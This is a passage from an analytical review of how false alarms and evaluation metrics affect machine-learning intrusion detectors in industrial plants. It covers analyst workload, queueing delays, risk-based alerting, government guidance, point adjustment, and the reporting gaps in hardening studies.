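Staff can add a rule that silences the alarm during scheduled flushes, although an attacker who learned the schedule could exploit the gap. They can't write a rule for scattered false alarms with no common cause, so if hardening adds alarms of this kind, the burden will grow by more than the false positive rate suggests. If the new alarms always occur in the same few situations, staff may be able to remove most of them in a week. None of the hardening studies sorted their new false positives this way, although someone who knows the plant could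 do it by going through a sample.

A learned detector is also harder to tune. Many of the tools in these interviews use signatures, which are written rules that describe known attacks, and an analyst can edit a bad one. Alahmadi and colleagues heard about a client that sells a type of folding table whose name matches a database command, so every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection. The centre couldn't switch that signature off, but everyone knew what caused the false alarms.

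A neural network has no such line to edit. Staff can raise the threshold, filter its alarms afterwards or retrain it, but retraining can have side effects, as when Ahsan and Liu's detector stopped catching port scans. Only two of the 20 people Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed reported using machine-learning tools. The relaxed attitude that Kokulu and colleagues found may therefore depend on a kind of correction that isn't possible with learned detectors.

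### What false alarms do to judgement

Both interview papers mention the 2013 breach of Target, the American retailer. A new $1.6 million detection tool raised an alarm about the attackers' software. A team in Bangalore passed it on to the main security centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have doubted the alarm, while Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons are unknown. Target's staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues say most centres don't let software act on its own because of their experience with false alarms.

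In an experiment reported in *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), 51 people each decided whether to escalate 50 alarms in a simulated alarm system. The alarms concerned "impossible travel", such as one user logging in from London and then from Moscow half an hour later. This may mean that someone has stolen the user's password, or only that the user has software that disguises their location. Participants had a written guide to telling these cases apart.

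*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) compared two groups of participants on the share of real attacks they caught, the precision of their escalations and the time they took. Half the alarms were false for one group of 25, and 43 of the 50 (86%) were false for the other group of 26. The group with more false alarms had lower precision and worked more slowly.

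The group that saw a larger share of false alarms would have lower precision even if both groups judged equally well, for example if everyone judged 75% of real alarms and 75% of false alarms correctly.

| | Real alarms escalated | False alarms escalated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% false | about 19 of 25 | about 6 of 25 | 75% |
| 86% false | about 5 of 7 | about 11 of 43 | 33% |

Precision falls by more than half even though the people are equally good at the task. That assumption is close to the overall result, in which an average of 75% of participants in one group and 76% in the other judged each alarm correctly. The experiment is weak evidence that false alarms damage judgement, but it does show that when more alarms are false, even careful staff will pass on more false alarms for each real one. The colleagues who receive their escalations then face a smaller version of the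 same problem.

The second group also did not start dismissing every alarm. Its members made 12 errors each on average, and they had only seven real alarms to miss, so an average of at least five errors per person must have been false alarms they escalated. They would have been right 86% of the time, ten percentage points more than they were, if they had never escalated an alarm.

But the median participant took about 19 seconds per alarm and finished all 50 in 15.6 minutes, which is hardly enough time to become tired or cynical. The 86% share of false alarms was also lower than that of the hypothetical detector on the electric utility's traffic, where hardening raised the share from about 95% to 97%. An experiment in which one alarm in seven is real is little help in judging the difference between one in 19 and one in 37.

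*Characterizing Human Performance*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, reports that analysts develop a bias towards "no threat" when false alarms are common. Researchers see this bias in the laboratory but have seldom studied it in real workplaces outside airport screening. The slides also note that if a detector raised alarms only for actual attacks, an analyst might never see an alarm. Staff would then have no practice in handling alarms, so zero false alarms may not be ideal, even if a detector could achieve it.

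### Staff who are almost fully occupied

False alarms also do harm when everyone judges them perfectly, because real alarms have to wait while staff deal with them. How long they wait depends mainly on how busy the staff already are. Suppose alerts arrive at random and a team investigates them one at a time, taking the same time for each. The average wait in the long run is

wait = time per alert × load / (2 × (1 − load))

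where the load is the number of alerts that arrive per hour divided by the number the team can handle. As the load approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. For a team that needs 30 seconds per alert and so can handle 120 an hour, the formula gives these waits:

| Alerts per hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 96 | 80% | 1 minute |
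| 108 | 90% | 2.3 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 5.8 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 30 minutes |

If hardening adds ten false alarms an hour, the average wait rises by less than a minute for a team that was handling 96 alerts an hour, but by more than 12 minutes for a team that was handling 108. A team that was handling 115 is pushed past its capacity. Its backlog grows by five alerts an hour, which amounts to an hour of work after a day.

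Ahsan and Liu estimated the damage that deliberate false alarms could do by simulating a team near its limit, which can investigate 120 alerts an hour and receives between 115 and 119. They report that the false alarms raised the waiting time of genuine alerts from 9.49 to 11.41 hours in a single day.

The paper calls this waiting time both "average" and "cumulative". An average of nine and a half hours per alert would mean a queue of more than 1,000 alerts, which a team that keeps up with its work wouldn't have. If the figure is instead the total for all the genuine alerts in a day, of which there are over 2,000, the increase is a few seconds per alert, which would be harmless.

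The set-up is odd in other ways. Only 0.8% to 16% of the alerts are false, so this centre deals with around 100 real attacks an hour, whereas in most centres the queue is already full of false alarms. As the paper describes it, the total number of alerts also stays the same when the share of false ones rises. The team would then be no busier, so it isn't clear why genuine alerts would wait longer.

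The simulation may also greatly underestimate the number of false alarms. Ahsan and Liu assume 50,000 devices that each send one message per second. If attackers controlled 1% of them and the detector flagged 80% of their messages, it would raise about 400 false alarms per second, or 1.4 million an hour. The simulation produces roughly one an hour because it treats the share of messages as if it were a share of alerts. A real centre would either group the alarms into a few alerts or be overwhelmed, depending almost entirely on how well the grouping worked.

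The two-hour figure is therefore a poor estimate. The general point about load still holds, and it suggests that researchers studying hardening can't call an increase in false alarms tolerable without knowing how busy the staff are. At the same load, alerts wait longer with a smaller team. At 97.5%, the formula gives an average wait of about 20 minutes for a team that can handle 60 alerts an hour and five minutes for one that can handle 240.

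### A time budget instead of a threshold

A centre can decide how much time to spend on alerts instead of setting an acceptable false-alarm rate. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, rank alerts by risk so that analysts can work down the list until their time runs out. The ranking uses simple signs, such as whether several different detection rules fired on the same machine within a short period and how rare each type of alert is.

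They tested it on eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test environments. On average, a randomly chosen real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% when they ranked alerts only by the rule's severity level.

Uetz and colleagues also collected reports from centres that had already adopted a version of the method. The share of true alerts rose from 7% to 33% at one centre, and the share of false alerts fell from 78% to 48% at another. These reports are anecdotal, but they come closer than the interviews to showing what people will accept. Before the change, a large majority of alerts at both centres were evidently false, and the centres found that bad enough to change something.

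A plant can use the same idea to set its own limit. If an analyst has two hours a day for the plant's alarms and needs ten minutes for each, the analyst can handle 12 a day. On a system that produces one record per second, that is a false positive rate of 0.014%, unless software groups the records. The detection rate at that false positive rate is the one that matters to the plant, and it may be much lower than the rate in a published table.

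When alerts are ranked, analysts never see the ones at the bottom, and an attacker who can produce false alarms might be able to fill the top. One sign that Uetz and colleagues use is a sudden accumulation of alerts on one machine, but a deliberate flood from a compromised device would look the same. Their tests don't cover a power grid or a water plant.

### What governments ask of operators

Nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the American and Australian cybersecurity authorities (CISA and ASD's ACSC), have published guidance on AI in operational technology. Their guidance lists false alarms among the risks of AI in a plant, because such alarms can cause unnecessary downtime, distract operators and lead to further human error.

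Under the guidance, owners and operators should know when a system is likely to fail, including how many false positives and false negatives to expect. They should also compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives. Axelsson made the same argument in 2000. An operator cannot follow this advice if the vendor quotes only accuracy.

Other recommendations relate less directly to hardening. Operators should test a system away from live equipment before using it, keep checking its performance, set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation, and limit how far AI can control equipment without a person involved. An operator who followed these recommendations for a hardened detector would need to remeasure its false alarms on data from the same plant after every retraining.

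But the agencies don't say how many false alarms are too many. In a fictional example in their guidance, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures. The company wants 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and it won't let the system use more than 80% of its network bandwidth. It requires only that erroneous alarms be "rare", come with context and not tire the operators.

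## How studies report the trade-off

Under government guidance, operators should find out how many false positives and false negatives to expect from a detector. Published studies often omit these numbers. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed how researchers evaluate intrusion detectors for industrial control systems. They narrowed 3,046 search results to 609 papers, published up to the end of 2021, that each propose a detector and test it on industrial data. The 2026 dissertation by Wolsing, a co-author of the review, uses the same data and adds a closer reading of 61 detectors.

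The review doesn't treat hardening separately, and it covers only work published before the studies by Ahsan and Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, and Merzouk and colleagues. But a hardening study takes the usual measurements before and after hardening, so any weakness in those measurements carries over to its results.

### What 609 papers gave their readers

| What the paper gives | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one of accuracy, precision, recall and F1 | 354 |
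| All four | 82 |
| The confusion matrix | 59 |
| No numerical measure of detection at all | 157 |
| Time needed to train or to classify | 136 |
| Delay before the first alarm | 48 |
| A clear pointer to source code | 21 |

Lamberts and colleagues counted 186 metrics, including variants such as weighted averages, and couldn't always work out how a paper had defined its metrics. Of the 265 papers that report recall, at least a fifth give no measure that depends on how the detector handles harmless data, so readers can't rule out that it flagged everything.

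Few studies report the confusion matrix, which is the most frustrating gap because researchers need its four counts to calculate the other scores anyway. Readers can derive every common ratio from the counts, but they can't recover the counts from an F1 score. Ghosh and colleagues' benchmark gives contradictory clean scores for the hardened BATADAL tree, and the four counts would have shown which was wrong.

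Two thirds of the papers in the review used only private data, although the share of public datasets has grown. The review found 35 public datasets, but 509 papers tested on a single dataset, public or private. SWaT and the gas-pipeline data that Perez and colleagues used appear in a fifth of all papers.

Lamberts and colleagues call two papers comparable if they share a dataset and a metric and one appeared in an earlier year. By that definition, the average paper could have compared its detector with at least six others but made only 0.5 comparisons. Papers on SWaT averaged 2.4 comparisons out of a possible 10. In Wolsing's table of 61 detectors, 43 have no comparison with another detector. An owner choosing between, say, a hardened neural network and GeCo can't compare them using a before-and-after test of the network, because that test doesn't include GeCo.

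### The same alarms, scored two ways

Even when two papers use the same metric, they may count different things. Wolsing illustrates this with two imaginary detectors on a timeline of 25 points, nine of which belong to two attacks. Detector A raises two brief alarms during the longer attack. Detector B detects that attack earlier, but its alarm continues after the attack ends. Each detector misses the shorter attack and raises one false alarm.

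| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack points flagged | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Harmless points flagged | 2 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Precision, counting points | 50% | 57% |
| F1, counting points | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Attacks detected | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| True and false alarms | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Precision, counting alarms | 67% | 50% |

(Wolsing's text at one point gives each detector two false alarms, but the table of scores gives one.)

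B looks much better than A if we count points, but worse if we count alarms. The staff would hardly notice a difference, except that B warns them earlier, which none of these scores measures.

Counting points also gives long attacks more weight. One attack accounts for 63% of the attack records in SWaT. That works out at about nine and a half hours, although Goh and colleagues give the maximum as one hour. A detector that missed this attack but flagged the other 35 from start to finish would have a recall of only 37%. Lamberts and colleagues found that a neural network called Seq2SeqNN had much lower recall than the other detectors because it missed the long attack, even though it detected most of the other attacks.

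The effect on a hardening study could be large. If a detector began to miss ten of the shorter attacks after retraining, its recall would fall by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 63 points if it began to miss only the long one. The one-class support vector machine in Ghosh and colleagues' benchmark detected 69% of the attack records, and those records could come from the long attack and little else.

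### How point adjustment inflates scores

Some researchers use a rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags at least one record during an attack, they count every record of that attack as detected. The idea is reasonable, since one alarm is enough to alert the staff, but the rule counts a detection as the attack's full length and a false alarm as only the records it covers.

In Wolsing's example, the longer attack must cover at least five of the nine attack points. Point adjustment would therefore raise A's F1 from 0.31 to at least 0.62 and B's from 0.50 to at least 0.58, even though the alarms are the same.

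On a long recording the inflation can be absurd. Suppose software flags 1% of SWaT's records at random. It catches 1% of the attack records, about 12% of the records it flags are attacks, and its F1 is 0.02. But an attack that lasts ten minutes has 600 records, and the chance of flagging at least one of them is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ = 99.8%

If the software happens to flag part of every attack, its adjusted recall is 100%, its adjusted precision is 93% and its F1 is 0.97, but it would also raise about 860 false alarms a day.

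Point adjustment can hide an increase in false positives from hardening in the same way. Suppose a detector flags at least one record in each of the 36 SWaT attacks and wrongly flags 1,000 harmless records, and hardening raises the 1,000 to 2,000. Adjusted precision falls only from 98% to 96%, because point adjustment counts all 54,584 attack records as hits. If each attack causes one alarm and each false positive is a separate alarm, the share of alarms that are real falls from 3.5% to 1.8%.

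### From a rate to alarms per day

A false positive rate has no meaning for staff until someone multiplies it by the number of events:

false alarms per day = false positive rate × harmless events per day / average number of events per alarm

The table applies a rate of 0.1% to four systems, assuming that almost all events are harmless and that each flagged event raises a separate alarm.

| System | Events per day | False alarms per day |
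|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, one record per hour | 24 | 0.024, or one every six weeks |
| Electric utility, as Morin and Moore assume | 2,000 | 2 |
| SWaT, one record per second | 86,400 | 86 |
| Erbacher's university campus | 2.9 billion | 2.9 million |

The average length of an alarm matters just as much. Wolsing points out that a five-minute false alarm on data with one record per second is 300 false positives when counted by record and one when counted by alarm. If hardening turned that alarm into 300 one-second alarms scattered over the day, the false positive rate per record would stay the same, but operators would have 300 alarms to investigate instead of one.

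Researchers also disagree about when an alarm is false. Wolsing ignores alarms within 60 seconds of an attack, since a plant may need time to recover, and mentions others who ignore an hour. Both choices are defensible, but if a hardened detector stays in alarm for half an hour after each attack, the alarms after the first minute count as false only under the 60-second rule.

A short test also gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. GeCo raised no false alarms in 6.7 hours on the simulated chemical process, but if false alarms come at random, a detector that averages ten a day still has about one chance in 16 of raising none in that time. Comparing two versions takes even more data. Suppose the original raises four false alarms on a recording and the hardened version raises eight. If both versions had the same underlying rate and their alarms were independent, a split at least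 that uneven would still occur about two times in five.

### Attack types left out of training

A detector can also have a high detection rate only because its training data included the test attacks. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this affects the scores of three classifiers that Perez and colleagues had published for the gas-pipeline data: a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network that processes packets in sequence. The data contain 35 types of attack in seven categories.

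(Kus and colleagues count 274,628 packets, 22% of them malicious. Wolsing gives 214,580 packets, 60,048 of them malicious, which would be 28%. Those two numbers add up to exactly 274,628, so the 214,580 are probably just the harmless packets, and 22% is the better figure.)

The researchers removed one category at a time from the training data but kept it in the test data. The random forest had detected 97.8% of the commands that maliciously change process settings. Without that category in training, it detected 2.2%. The neural network's detection rate for commands that change the state of devices fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. (The paper's abstract puts the lowest rates between 3.2% and 14.7%, which doesn't match the 2.2% in its results.)

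Detection stayed high for some attack categories. The random forest and the neural network still caught practically all attacks that use command codes absent from normal operation, while the support vector machine caught 54%. Precision never fell by more than 1.6 percentage points, so a study that reported only precision would not have shown the sharp drop in detection.

With single attack types left out of training, the classifiers could still detect false pressure readings far outside the plausible range, but they struggled with false readings inside the normal range. A random forest trained only on the in-range false readings also caught the out-of-range ones. Jia and colleagues' tamper check likewise generalised from small alterations to large ones, but not from large to small. A hardening study that trains on small alterations and tests on larger ones may therefore be using an easy test.

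In the same paper, the random forest recognised 99.8% of harmless packets when it trained on all seven categories of attack and 100%, after rounding, when it trained on only one. At the 2,000 packets a day that Morin and Moore assume for their electric utility, a false positive rate of 0.2% would mean about four false alarms a day. Adding a new kind of attack to the training data, as adversarial training does, may therefore raise false alarms. The evidence is weak, because the forest also had fewer attack records to train on when it used one category, and the neural network sometimes got worse with a single category.

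The experiment covers one laboratory dataset and three classifiers. Kus and colleagues also wanted to include detectors from four recent papers, but only one of the researchers they contacted replied, saying that the main author had left the laboratory. The team rebuilt the detectors from their published descriptions but couldn't reproduce the reported results.

### What an inflated baseline does to the measured cost

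The cost of hardening is the difference between a detector's clean scores with and without it. If both scores are too high, the difference may still be wrong, because hardening may affect the detection of known and new attacks differently.

This invented example uses detection rates in the range that Kus and colleagues found. The usual test splits the records at random and contains only attacks of known types. In the plant, half of the attacks are of new types.

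| | Known attacks | New attacks | Usual test | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 98% | 30% | 98% | 64% |
| Hardened, loses generality | 97% | 15% | 97% | 56% |
| Hardened, memorises less | 93% | 35% | 93% | 64% |

The usual test would lead an owner to pick the wrong version. It shows performance falling by one percentage point for the version that loses generality and by five points for the version that memorises less, but the actual drops are eight points and zero.

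A baseline can also be so inflated that the cost of hardening can't be measured against it. The formatting flaw in Edge-IIoTset may have caused this problem for Ahsan and Liu's false positive rate. When the baseline is very poor, as with Anthi and colleagues' classifiers, almost any change to the training data may improve results, which can hide the cost.

Testing on known attacks also distorts the choice between types of detector. Kus and colleagues note that detectors trained only on normal operation generally detect fewer attacks and produce more false positives than classifiers. Part of that gap in detection may exist only because the classifiers were trained on the test attacks.

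### The best method changes with the metric

Researchers at RWTH Aachen University compared methods for sorting continuous sensor readings, such as a tank level, into a few discrete labels for a detector to use. One method had the highest accuracy, another had the highest recall, and a third did best on metrics that combine timing and detection, according to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*. The study compared methods for one step in preparing the data, and did not compare whole detectors or examine hardening.

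Lamberts and colleagues found much the same with whole detectors, though only on one of their two datasets. They ran ten published detectors, five on the gas-pipeline data and five on SWaT. On the gas-pipeline data, where each attack is a single packet, nearly every metric ranked the detectors in the same order. On SWaT, Invariant came first on many metrics, but a plot of its output showed so many short false alarms that the researchers judged it the least usable of the five. A detector that does little more than check whether readings stay within bounds came first on a newer version of F1 that accounts for the timing of alarms.

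Newer metrics also have faults. Lamberts and colleagues compared published detectors with software that raises alarms at random half the time. The random software outscored two of the detectors on one metric designed to keep random alarms from scoring well.

Researchers who choose a metric after seeing their results could make the same hardening seem to have no drawback or a large one. Lamberts and colleagues suggest that whoever creates a dataset should also specify its metrics, as the creators of the HAI dataset did. That would help, although a dataset's creators can't know how many false alarms a particular plant's operators will accept.

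### What a study needs to report

Lamberts and colleagues also recommend that researchers who can't share their code publish the detector's raw output, meaning a list of the records it flagged. With that list and the dataset's labels, readers could calculate any score they wanted, including ones that nobody has invented yet. For a hardening study, two such lists would cover much of what a reader needs to judge the trade-off:

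- Clean results for the original and the hardened detector, as counts of true and false positives and negatives. Anthi and colleagues had a clean test set but didn't publish the retrained classifiers' scores on it, and Mustafa and colleagues had no unhardened detector to compare with.

- The same counts for each type of attack. Ahsan and Liu published scores by type, which is how we know that their main detector stopped recognising port scans while its accuracy barely moved. Merzouk and colleagues gave only overall accuracy. In datasets like SWaT, where attacks aren't repeated, a list of the attacks detected would do.

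- False alarms per day at a threshold fixed before the test, along with the rule for grouping records and the length of the recording. Flatscher and colleagues instead chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score. The study should also describe the conditions of the recording. Help Net Security reports a simulation by the Aachen researchers in which a disturbed wireless link kept roughly the same average time between packets as a wired one but made it vary about three times as much, enough to set off false alarms in detectors that rely on timing.

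- Results for an attack type and an alteration method that the training data did not contain. Gurung and colleagues altered their training and test records in the same way. Kus and colleagues' procedure of leaving out one type at a time would work for alteration methods too.

- The spread of results over several training runs, including runs that retrain the detector without any altered data. Ahsan and Liu didn't report such a control, and Flatscher and colleagues gave one score per version. Even Kus and colleagues published only averages over five splits of the data and called the differences between the splits irrelevant to their analysis.

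- The time per record, the training time, the memory and the hardware. Merzouk and colleagues gave no running times for their input cleaner. In the review, only 12 of the 609 papers reported memory use. It can decide whether a detector runs at all: when the Aachen researchers tried a detector based on a large language model on the whole SWaT process, it needed more than the 96 GB available on their machine.
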